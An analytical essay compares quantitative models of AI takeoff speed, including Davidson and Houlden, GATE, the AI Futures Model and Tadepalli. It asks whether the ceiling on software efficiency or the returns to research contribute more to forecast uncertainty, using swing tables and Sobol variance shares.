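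In a simple version with no help from AI, human research and rising budgets close a 4-OOM gap in about 8 years. Adding more realistic bottlenecks lengthens this to 12 years, and letting AI speed up research and the economy shortens it to 5. The median in the Monte Carlo simulation is about 3 years, with 10% of runs taking less than 0.8 years and 10% taking more than 12.5.

The model in Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* has separate ceilings for hardware and software. Both use the straight-line decline in r that Davidson and Houlden later adopted. In an appendix, Davidson writes that the hardware ceiling has no significant effect on the results if it is at least 10^25 operations per dollar. He gives no equivalent figure for software in that appendix.

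Davidson traces most takeoffs that last less than a year to two causes. One is a small FLOP gap combined with plenty of room to devote more of the world's chips to a single training run. The other is that AI might automate much of AI research before it can do 20 per cent of tasks in the wider economy. The total compute needed to train human-level AI also matters, because a low requirement rules out a large FLOP gap. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which presents Epoch AI's code and simulations for the project, describes its analysis of which parameters matter most as "superficial", so a low rank there would be weak evidence that an input is unimportant.

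A rough calculation suggests that the software ceiling might matter only moderately. Davidson's median estimate was that training human-level AI would take 10^36 operations with 2020 methods. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10^24, so effective compute had to grow by about 11.5 OOMs. The human brain learns with about 12 OOMs fewer operations than his median estimate, which suggests about 12 OOMs of room for software. If software supplied half of the growth, it would use about half of that room, and r would fall to half its starting value. Software progress would slow noticeably, but better chips and bigger budgets would keep effective compute growing.

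In the report, Davidson also put the chance of a software-only explosion on a fixed stock of chips at about 65 per cent, and guessed that progress would keep accelerating for 2 to 3 OOMs. These are OOMs of useful cognitive output per operation, so 2.5 OOMs means that the same chips do about 300 times as much useful thinking. That is about 8 doublings, as many as fit into a single OOM of headroom in his later model with Houlden.

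The later model's inputs imply a much longer acceleration, lasting about 42 doublings with 11 OOMs of headroom and an r of 1.9, which is in the middle of the assumed values above 1. Davidson's 2023 guess was therefore much closer to Erdil and Barnett's estimate of less than one OOM.

According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the Full Takeoff Model predicted human-level AI in 2040 with Davidson's original settings, but newer data on chips and algorithms move its median forecast to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

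### A ceiling in a model of the world economy

*GATE* (2025) describes a model of AI and the world economy that Ege Erdil started at Epoch AI. In the model, an imaginary planner divides world output among consumption, chips, hardware and software research, and other capital to make people as well off as possible over time. More capable AI automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more AI.

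GATE's software ceiling acts directly on the speed of progress:

growth rate of software = growth rate without a ceiling × share of the headroom left

The formula measures headroom in orders of magnitude. Halfway to the ceiling, software improves half as fast as it otherwise would, and nine-tenths of the way there, a tenth as fast. Davidson and Houlden's ceiling lowers r instead, so its effect on speed depends on r's starting value.

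Epoch AI's default ceiling is unclear, because the paper's table and its explanation give different figures: 10,000 and 100,000 times the efficiency of software at the start of 2025. Users can choose any ceiling from 50 times to 100 million times that efficiency, or 1.7 to 8 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Davidson and Houlden assumed 9 to 19 OOMs from a similar starting date in their variant with a gradual start, so the two ranges don't overlap.

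The disagreement comes mostly from how Epoch AI weighed the evidence. *GATE* offers three rough estimates. The first uses a theoretical result about the smallest network that can fit a dataset smoothly. For ImageNet, a standard set of labelled images, this result suggests training could take about 10 OOMs fewer operations than a leading image classifier used. The second compares AI with human learning and gives about 12 OOMs. The third starts from the improvement in algorithms since 2014, about 4 OOMs, and gives a better than even chance of another 4.

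The default of 10,000, or 4 OOMs, is close to the third estimate and far below the other two. But if software has a better than even chance of gaining at least 4 more OOMs, the median estimate of the limit should be above 4 OOMs, so the default is low even by the third argument. Epoch AI calls the parameter "highly speculative".

The next table applies GATE's formula to different ceilings. It assumes that, without a ceiling, software would grow at GATE's starting rate of 70 per cent a year, compounded continuously. The figures do not come from the full model, in which the planner would also change how much to spend on research.

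| Software ceiling | Improvement after 3 years | Improvement after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 5 times | 26 times |
| 10,000 times | 6.5 times | 135 times |
| 100,000 times | 6.8 times | 190 times |
| 100 million times | 7.3 times | 340 times |
| None | 8.2 times | 1,100 times |

Raising the ceiling on software efficiency gains from 10,000 to 100 million times increases efficiency by only 11 per cent after three years, but by a factor of 2.5 after ten. If research went three times as fast, the ten-year difference would appear after three years and four months. The ceiling therefore matters more to forecasts that assume rapid progress, even over a short period.

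Progress in GATE can't speed up much through software alone, because the input to software research is money and better software doesn't make each dollar of research go further. Ten times as much spending raises the pace by only 38 per cent at the default setting. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, explain that software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000 per cent a year. They conclude that GATE can't produce a software intelligence explosion of the kind people usually describe. The model's ceiling on software can therefore only slow progress that is already more gradual.

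Potlogea and Ho's published tests measure how fast the economy grows and do not vary the software ceiling. In their model, growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI can do only 30 per cent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho tried to lower this growth by reducing the benefit from research spending, making investors unsure how much AI could automate, and preventing displaced workers from moving to other tasks. With all three changes, growth is still 12 per cent a year when AI can do 40 per cent of tasks, and it passes 30 per cent a year around full automation.

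*GATE* leaves it to users to test the ceiling, and suggests raising or removing the limits on hardware and software as one experiment. It would be sensible to repeat any such run with slightly different settings, because Epoch AI warns in the model's documentation that some results are errors in the search for the best investment plan, and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns.

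GATE also doesn't test Davidson's finding about hardware limits, because its default limit works out at about 10^24 operations per dollar over a chip's lifetime. That is a tenth of the lowest limit he said made no significant difference.

Ryan Greenblatt, who spent about three hours reviewing the paper for Epoch AI, found it unclear how the model handled diminishing returns to software research near the limits and the effect of more capable AI on research productivity. The formula above clears up the first point, at least for the published paper. The second is a more serious problem for studying a software-only explosion, because GATE leaves out the direct link from better AI researchers to faster software progress.

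### Research taste and the limits of intelligence

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, released a new model in December 2025. The model includes the link that GATE lacks, but its central input is "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The group expects any software explosion to come mainly from better taste, because faster coding helps less and less once a shortage of chips delays experiments.

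In the first of the simulation's three stages, AI becomes able to do all the coding at a leading AI company. In the second, its research taste matches that of the best human researcher, so it can do all the research too. In the third, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence, becoming superintelligent on the way. The group defines a superintelligence as an AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional. The company's supply of chips grows throughout the simulation.

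Progress can accelerate through taste alone if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The forum version of the announcement, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), and its comments contain enough of the equations to show how this works. Let m be the number of times research taste doubles when effective compute doubles, and β the number of times the next proportional improvement doubles in difficulty when software efficiency doubles. If the supply of chips and the contribution from coding stay fixed, then:

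growth rate of software ∝ S^(m − β)

S is software efficiency, m is how strongly research taste improves as S rises, and β is how strongly the next improvement becomes harder to find. Growth accelerates only if m is larger than β. At the median values of 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, doubling software efficiency makes research taste 19 per cent better but makes the next improvement 24 per cent harder to find, so progress slows.

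The group measures acceleration by how long AI takes to double its contribution to research speed. Each doubling takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before, or about 20 per cent longer at the median.

The ratio m/β plays the same role as Davidson and Houlden's r. Its median is about 0.79, compared with 1.2 for r. The ratio is above 1 in 38 per cent of simulations using inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, while r is above 1 in 58 per cent of Davidson and Houlden's draws. The announcement also gives a separate 38 per cent figure, which is the chance that takeoff is at least as fast as the median of the group's earlier *AI 2027* model.

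In about 17 per cent of Lifland's runs, progress accelerates enough that each doubling takes less than 70 per cent as long as the previous one. In the later model by Davidson and Houlden, the same acceleration would require an r above about 2.1, which about a quarter of draws have. So the two groups disagree more about whether progress will accelerate at all than about the chance of a very sharp acceleration.

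The condition leaves out coding, extra chips and the limits of intelligence, so a different limit would not change the 38 per cent, though it could affect how quickly AI becomes superintelligent. Lifland's simulations give a 26 per cent chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and 43 per cent within three. Many runs without a taste-only acceleration still reach superintelligence, because the supply of chips keeps growing.

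Lifland's own forecasts are higher, at 30 and 60 per cent, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Those effects would help AI become superintelligent even if software progress slowed.

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the limits of intelligence slow the takeoff to superintelligence somewhat but usually don't affect it greatly. The announcement includes no more direct test of the ceiling than this, and it doesn't give takeoff times with and without the limits. The group also published a sensitivity analysis that one of its members calls "basic". In the forum discussion, a commenter who had discussed the model with its developers listed the inputs that stood out.

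The time from automated coding to superintelligence depends most on how quickly research taste improves as effective compute grows. Several other inputs can lengthen it to more than six and a half years, including the gap between median and top human researchers, the rate of software progress in 2024, how much a shortage of chips for experiments slows research, and how good the first automated coder's research taste is. One of the least certain inputs is the speed of research with unlimited coding labour, with a 90 per cent interval of 2 to 201 times the normal pace.

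The commenter's list includes how far AI must surpass the best human researchers before it can outperform top experts at virtually every cognitive task, but it doesn't include the ceiling. Requiring a larger lead over human researchers can lengthen the forecast considerably, even if the limits of intelligence don't change.

Another member of the group explains in the discussion that at least one of the limits applies to research taste. A cap on taste is less restrictive than a cap on efficiency. If taste stopped improving and the other inputs to research stayed constant, each doubling of software would take 24 per cent longer than the last, but software would never stop improving. Someone who enters 11 OOMs of headroom in Davidson and Houlden's model therefore has no directly equivalent number to enter in this one.

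### An uncertain stopping point

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse take a much simpler approach in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They assume that progress is equally likely to stop at any point in the remaining headroom, measured in doublings. An explosion therefore covers half the headroom on average, and doubling the headroom doubles the explosion's expected size.

The sensitivity follows directly from the assumption. The table below works it out for the bottom, middle and top of Davidson and Houlden's range.

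| Headroom | Expected size | Chance of at least 3 OOMs | Chance of at least 10 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 OOMs | 3 OOMs | 50% | 0% |
| 11 OOMs | 5.5 OOMs | 73% | 9% |
| 16 OOMs | 8 OOMs | 81% | 38% |

These are the chances of ever getting that far. Extra headroom changes the chance of a very large explosion more than the chance of a moderate one, as in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, even though this calculation has no r and no feedback loop. Much of that pattern comes from how close each threshold is to the limit.

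The expected efficiency gain is proportional to headroom only if it is counted in doublings or orders of magnitude (OOMs). As a raw multiple, the expected gain depends almost entirely on the few cases that get close to the limit. Raising the headroom from 6 to 11 OOMs multiplies the expected raw gain by about 55,000, while the expected number of OOMs less than doubles.

A uniform distribution is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but it implies that raising the limit moves every possible stopping point outwards. A shortage of chips for experiments could end the process after 2 OOMs, however far away the limit was. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of such a shortage, and the stopping point is otherwise uniformly distributed up to the limit. Doubling the headroom from 6 to 12 OOMs would then raise the expected size from 2.5 to 4 OOMs, an increase of 60 per cent, compared with 100 per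 cent under the uniform distribution alone.

### Milestones and limits

A forecast that ends at a milestone doesn't depend on how far AI could go afterwards. In Lifland's 26 per cent estimate, for instance, a run that stops just past superintelligence counts the same as one that continues for another 10 orders of magnitude. A software limit can prevent AI from reaching a milestone only if AI hits the limit first, and even then more chips might get it to the milestone.

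| Forecast | Endpoint | Distance | Does computing power grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | AI can automate all cognitive tasks, starting from 20% | About 4 OOMs | Yes |
| AI Futures Model | Superintelligent AI researcher, starting from the best human taste | About 4.6 OOMs | Yes |
| Davidson and Houlden | Three years of progress in one year | 3 OOMs | No |
| Davidson and Houlden | Ten years of progress in one year | 10 OOMs | No |

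The figure of 4.6 OOMs in the second row is a rough calculation from the model's median inputs. Top human researchers get about 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as median ones, a skill the model calls taste. The AI Futures Project defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one whose lead over the top human is twice the top human's lead over the median researcher. The model measures these leads in standard deviations, and taste grows exponentially with them, so such an AI would have about 50 times the taste of a median researcher. Taste doubles 0.248 times for each doubling of effective compute, so getting there from the top human level takes about 15 doublings of effective compute, or 4.6 OOMs.

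Even the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range, 6 OOMs, is beyond that point. Of the endpoints in the table, only ten years of progress in one year falls within that range. GATE has no single endpoint because it also simulates economic growth after full automation. In GATE, a lower software ceiling means the same chips can run fewer AI workers, so the limit affects the results even once AI can do every task.

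A limit beyond the milestone can still greatly delay the forecast date for reaching it if returns start falling early. This happens in Davidson and Houlden's median run when the limit is only slightly beyond the milestone. The AI Futures Project found that limits had only a modest effect on the takeoff to superintelligence, but its simulated company keeps getting more chips, and a company with a fixed stock would have nothing to make up for the slowdown in software.

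## Whether headroom or returns contributes more to forecast uncertainty

Returns to research account for more of the uncertainty about whether AI progress accelerates and how fast it gets, while headroom accounts for more of the uncertainty about how far software eventually improves. Making ten years of progress in one year requires both fast progress and enough headroom, so which factor contributes more to uncertainty about that outcome depends on the ranges that forecasters assume for each.

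### What it means to contribute more

One way to compare two inputs is by their swings, meaning how much the result changes when each input alone moves from the bottom of its range to the top. This comparison doesn't account for how likely the extreme values are.

Finnveden's tests, which either removed the ceiling or started r at 3.6, show how often the remaining constraint still limits the takeoff, but not how much learning the true value of either input would reduce a forecaster's uncertainty.

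The first-order Sobol index measures that gain as the share of the outcome's variance that would vanish on average:

S = 1 − E[Var(Y | X)] ÷ Var(Y)

Y is the outcome and X is the input. Var(Y | X) is the variance in Y that remains after learning X, and E averages over the possible values of X. If Y is a yes-or-no outcome and the probability of yes is q, its variance is q(1 − q).

Suppose an outcome requires both high returns and a distant limit, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of being true. The outcome then has a probability of 4 per cent and a variance of 0.0384. If a forecaster learns that returns are high, which happens 20 per cent of the time, the outcome's probability rises to 20 per cent and its variance to 0.16. Otherwise, the outcome is impossible and its variance is zero. Learning whether returns are high therefore reduces the variance to 0.032 on average, a drop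 of 17 per cent.

By the same calculation, headroom also has an index of 17 per cent. The other 67 per cent comes from the interaction between the two. A forecaster who learned only one of them would usually remain almost as uncertain as before, although learning both would settle the question.

More generally, if an outcome requires two independent conditions with probabilities a and b, the index for the first is b(1 − a) ÷ (1 − ab). The less likely condition always has the larger index.

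### Whether an explosion happens

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) calculates Sobol indices for whether a software intelligence explosion happens at all. In the paper's model, AI research consists of many tasks, and AI can do only some of them. The number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay fixed. Better AI speeds up research by doing a larger share of the tasks (which Tadepalli calls "capability") and by getting more work out of each chip on the tasks it can already do ("efficiency").

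Neither kind of improvement is enough alone. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster but progress still has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion requires both of these ratios to be above 1:

efficiency returns = efficiency growth ÷ research labour growth

capability returns = (k × s × time-horizon growth) ÷ ((1 − σ) × research labour growth)

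The efficiency ratio is a version of r that counts only efficiency gains. The capability ratio uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. Software accounts for a share s of the growth in that horizon. The parameter k describes how research hours are spread over short and long tasks. When k is 1.31, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. The parameter σ measures how easily extra output on some tasks makes up for a shortage on others.

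Tadepalli drew these six inputs at random 200,000 times. The table converts the growth rates to doublings per year.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Share of variance in whether an explosion happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | 1.33 doublings a year | 0.61 to 2.9 | 45% |
| Research labour growth | 1.24 doublings a year | 0.92 to 1.66 | 11% |
| Spread of task lengths (k) | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 2% |
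| Substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 2% |
| Software's share of horizon growth (s) | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | 1% |
| Time-horizon growth | 2.8 doublings a year | 2.3 to 3.4 | 0% |
| All inputs except efficiency growth, learned together | – | – | 24% |

An explosion happens in 49 per cent of draws. Efficiency returns have a median of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. They exceed 1 in 56 per cent of draws, while capability returns exceed 1 in 85 per cent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from past AI development.

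The evidence on efficiency comes from four estimates. Half the weight goes to the falling price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, which implies a 3.2-fold gain a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The other half is shared by three estimates based on training. In two of them, the compute needed for a given result has halved every 8.4 months for language models and every 9 months for image recognition. The third counts only improvements useful at every scale and gives a gain of 9 per cent a year. For research labour, Tadepalli uses the growth in staff at AI companies since late 2022.

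The evidence for k is also thin. It comes from METR's timings of people doing 96 software and research tasks, only 15 of which took longer than four hours. But k accounts for only 2 per cent of the variance, because baseline capability returns are 3.45, far above the threshold of 1. Lowering either k to the bottom of its range or σ to zero would still leave them at about 1.4, and only the two changes together bring them below 1. Efficiency returns, by contrast, start so close to 1 that a reduction of about 6 per cent would reverse the baseline answer.

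Tadepalli also reports how often the two conditions hold together, which makes it possible to estimate how much learning about each would reduce the variance. Learning whether efficiency returns exceed 1 would remove about 75 per cent of it, and learning whether capability returns exceed 1 would remove about 16 per cent.

This is good evidence that returns account for most of the uncertainty about whether progress can sustain its own acceleration. It can't show how much headroom contributes to the size of an explosion, because the model has no ceiling. Tadepalli defines an explosion as acceleration that continues as AI technology improves without limit. With any finite ceiling, acceleration would eventually stop in every draw, so no draw would count as an explosion.

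The model also never reaches full automation of research, the point where the Davidson and Houlden simulation begins. It leaves out experimental compute too, so a shortage of chips for experiments could prevent an explosion in draws that Tadepalli counts as successes.

### Published estimates of returns

Tadepalli compares these efficiency returns with earlier estimates of r. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a range of 1 to 4. In 2024, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r for computer chess, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* includes estimates for language models and computer vision.

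| Source | Central estimate of r | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | AI efficiency at a fixed level of performance |
| Forethought (Eth and Davidson) | – | 1 to 4 | Software doubling times in several fields |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Computer vision, with adjustments |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Language models |
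| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Computer vision |

These numbers don't all measure the same thing. When Davidson and Houlden count only the efficiency of running AI and leave out their adjustments for conditions during an intelligence explosion, they get an r of about 1 to 2. Tadepalli's 1.07 is at the low end of that range.

Five of the six ranges for r include values on both sides of 1 or start exactly at 1, so most of the evidence leaves open whether progress would speed up or slow down. This matters because, by Chan and colleagues' calculation, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else held research back.

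### Swings in peak speed

The Davidson–Houlden model's formula for peak pace shows how much the peak changes across each input's range. The next table lists how many times higher the peak is at the top of each range than at the bottom, with p set at 0.3 except where p itself varies. The last column uses the literal 3.3 doublings per OOM instead of the simulation's eight. Davidson and Houlden did not publish the figures in this table.

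| Input | Values of the other inputs | Swing at 8 doublings per OOM | Swing at 3.3 doublings per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up (f), 2 to 32 | Any | 16-fold | 16-fold |
| Starting r, 1.2 to 3.6 | Headroom of 11 OOMs | 620-fold | 14-fold |
| Headroom, 6 to 16 OOMs | r starts at 1.2 | 1.3-fold | 1.1-fold |
| Headroom, 6 to 16 OOMs | r starts at 3.6 | 440-fold | 13-fold |
| Parallel-labour exponent (p), 0.15 to 0.6 | r starts at 3.6, headroom of 11 OOMs | 23,000-fold | 65-fold |

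The row for r covers only the upper half of its range. Below 1, r has no effect on the peak.

Varying headroom can change the forecast peak speed very little or almost as much as varying r does. At eight doublings per OOM, headroom's effect exceeds the 16-fold swing from the initial speed-up, f, only when r starts above about 2.1, as it does in a quarter of draws. In the other three-quarters, someone forecasting peak speed would learn more from f than from headroom.

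### Variance shares with a ceiling

The same formula can be turned into variance shares. It is best to use the logarithm of the peak, because in raw multiples a few extreme draws would account for nearly all the variance. Measured against the pace before ASARA:

log₂(peak pace) = log₂ f + 8 × p × H × h

H is the headroom in OOMs, and h depends only on the starting r and is zero when r is below 1. Because the draws are independent, the variance of this expression can be calculated from the means and variances of f, p, H and h.

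The table gives the results along with rough shares for three other outcomes. The shares for three and ten years of progress come from numerical integration over the assumed ranges and could be off by several percentage points. The last column includes p and all combinations of inputs.

| Outcome | Returns (r) | Headroom | Initial speed-up (f) | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak pace, as a logarithm | 67% | 3% | 8% | 22% |
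| Whether three years of progress fit in one year | About 70% | Under 1% | About 5% | About 25% |
| Whether ten years of progress fit in one year | About 35% | About 17% | About 1% | About 47% |
| Final size in OOMs, given unlimited time | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At 3.3 doublings per OOM, r's share of the variance in peak pace falls to 48 per cent and f's rises to 34 per cent, but headroom's is still only 2 per cent. Headroom has a large effect when r is high, but this adds little to its own share because most draws have an r too low for headroom to matter. Most of its effect appears in combination with other inputs. Counting every combination that includes headroom raises its share from 3 to 8 per cent, while the equivalent share for r is 83 per cent.

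For forecasts of ten years of progress in one year, the largest share of the variance comes from inputs in combination. Finnveden's rule, which requires headroom of at least 11 OOMs and r above 1.5, explains most of this. Half of draws meet the headroom condition and 40 per cent meet the condition on r, so the formula for two conditions gives 38 per cent of the variance to r, 25 per cent to headroom and 38 per cent to their combination. Returns contribute more than headroom because draws are slightly more likely to fail the condition on r.

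Whether returns or headroom contributes more to the uncertainty also depends on the forecast's time horizon. In a grid of nine runs with r starting at 0.6, 1.2 or 2.4 and headroom of 7, 10.5 or 14 OOMs, r accounts for 85 per cent of the variance in first-year progress and headroom for 7 per cent. With unlimited time, headroom would account for all of the variance in total progress.

### Whether the ranking survives other assumptions

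Critics think that 6 to 16 OOMs is too narrow a range for headroom, which could make headroom's share of the variance too low. Widening the range makes little difference to the results for peak pace. A range of 4 to 20 OOMs raises headroom's share from 3 per cent to 5 per cent, and a range of 1 to 30 OOMs raises it to 9 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for r.

The ten-year outcome is more sensitive to the range, and the effect depends on which end moves. This table shows the results of applying Finnveden's rule to several ranges, with the chance that r starts above 1.5 held at 40 per cent.

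| Range for headroom | Draws with at least 11 OOMs | Share for r | Share for headroom | Share for the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 16 OOMs | 50% | 38% | 25% | 38% |
| 6 to 22 OOMs | 69% | 57% | 17% | 26% |
| 4 to 20 OOMs | 56% | 44% | 23% | 34% |
| 1 to 16 OOMs | 33% | 23% | 31% | 46% |

Raising the top of the headroom range makes headroom less important to the ten-year outcome, even though the limit itself becomes more uncertain. More draws then have plenty of room, so the outcome depends mostly on whether returns, r, are high enough. Lowering the bottom of the range has the opposite effect and makes headroom contribute more than returns. A critic who thinks the limit could be much further away than Davidson and Houlden allow therefore has even more reason to focus on r when forecasting ten years of progress.

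The ranking changes again for a more extreme outcome, 15 years of progress in one year. If this required an r above 1.5 and at least 15 OOMs of headroom, headroom would account for 38 per cent of the variance and r for 6 per cent. Only 10 per cent of the original draws have that much headroom. If headroom ranged from 6 to 22 OOMs instead, the two shares would be close, at 27 per cent for headroom and 32 per cent for r.

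Sobol indices are also harder to interpret when the inputs depend on each other, as r and headroom do. Learning that the limit is distant should raise one's estimate of r, so part of the benefit of learning about headroom would come from what it reveals about returns. Assuming a steady decline, this effect is small, because headroom accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of r.

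If the link between headroom and r were much stronger, it would be meaningless to ask which contributes more to the uncertainty. If draws with more headroom always had a higher r, learning either input would reveal the other, so each would account for all of the variance in the ten-year outcome.

None of the takeoff models discussed so far has a published variance share for headroom, so the shares given here for the Davidson–Houlden model are only rough calculations. Anyone could easily get a proper estimate by applying pick-freeze, the method Tadepalli used, to Davidson and Houlden's code. Pick-freeze runs a simulation on pairs of draws that share the value of one input, in this case headroom, and differ in all the others. The more closely the two results in each pair agree, the larger that input's share of the variance.

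### Which measurements would help

Better data on r would be the most useful place to start, partly because it would show whether headroom is worth studying. If r turned out to be 1.2 when ASARA arrives, the simulated odds of ten years of progress in one year would fall to almost zero for any headroom in the assumed range. If r were 2.4, the odds would rise to about 50 per cent, and headroom would account for roughly 80 per cent of the remaining variance.

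Tadepalli recommends measuring how quickly efficiency improves in frontier models and how that rate responds to research effort. The existing price data cover only a small set of open-weight models, and they run from April 2024 to November 2025, while the staffing data go back to 2022. AI companies could fix both problems by recording how much compute their own models need to reach a fixed score and how much research labour they used over the same period.

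Research labour is getting harder to count because AI systems now do part of the work. Chan and colleagues say that better estimates of r require companies to report how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers. Without that breakdown, a company might attribute an efficiency gain to its human staff when the gain came from a larger budget for chips.

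Experiments could help separate the effects of staff, compute and AI assistance, which are hard to tell apart in past data because all three have grown together. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues for targeted trials because the historical estimates rest on weak data and models that may have the wrong form. For example, a company could give similar research teams the same number of chips but different amounts of AI labour, then compare the efficiency gains they find.

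Data on AI capabilities would help reduce a smaller part of the uncertainty. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it has published only the totals. With the full list, researchers could check the assumption that a task's length determines whether AI can do it.

The most direct way to measure headroom is Davidson's suggestion to test how much developers could now improve on GPT-2 or GPT-3 with the same training compute. This would not show where the limit is, but a gain much larger than 2 OOMs would weaken the argument that 10 more OOMs is implausible.

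Researchers could also study the individual gains in Davidson and Houlden's list. The largest is a guess of 1 to 5 OOMs from giving a brain-sized network enough data, and its uncertainty accounts for 4 of the 10 OOMs between the list's lowest and highest totals. Evidence on whether language-model scaling laws apply to brain-like learning would therefore narrow the range more than equally good evidence on any other item.
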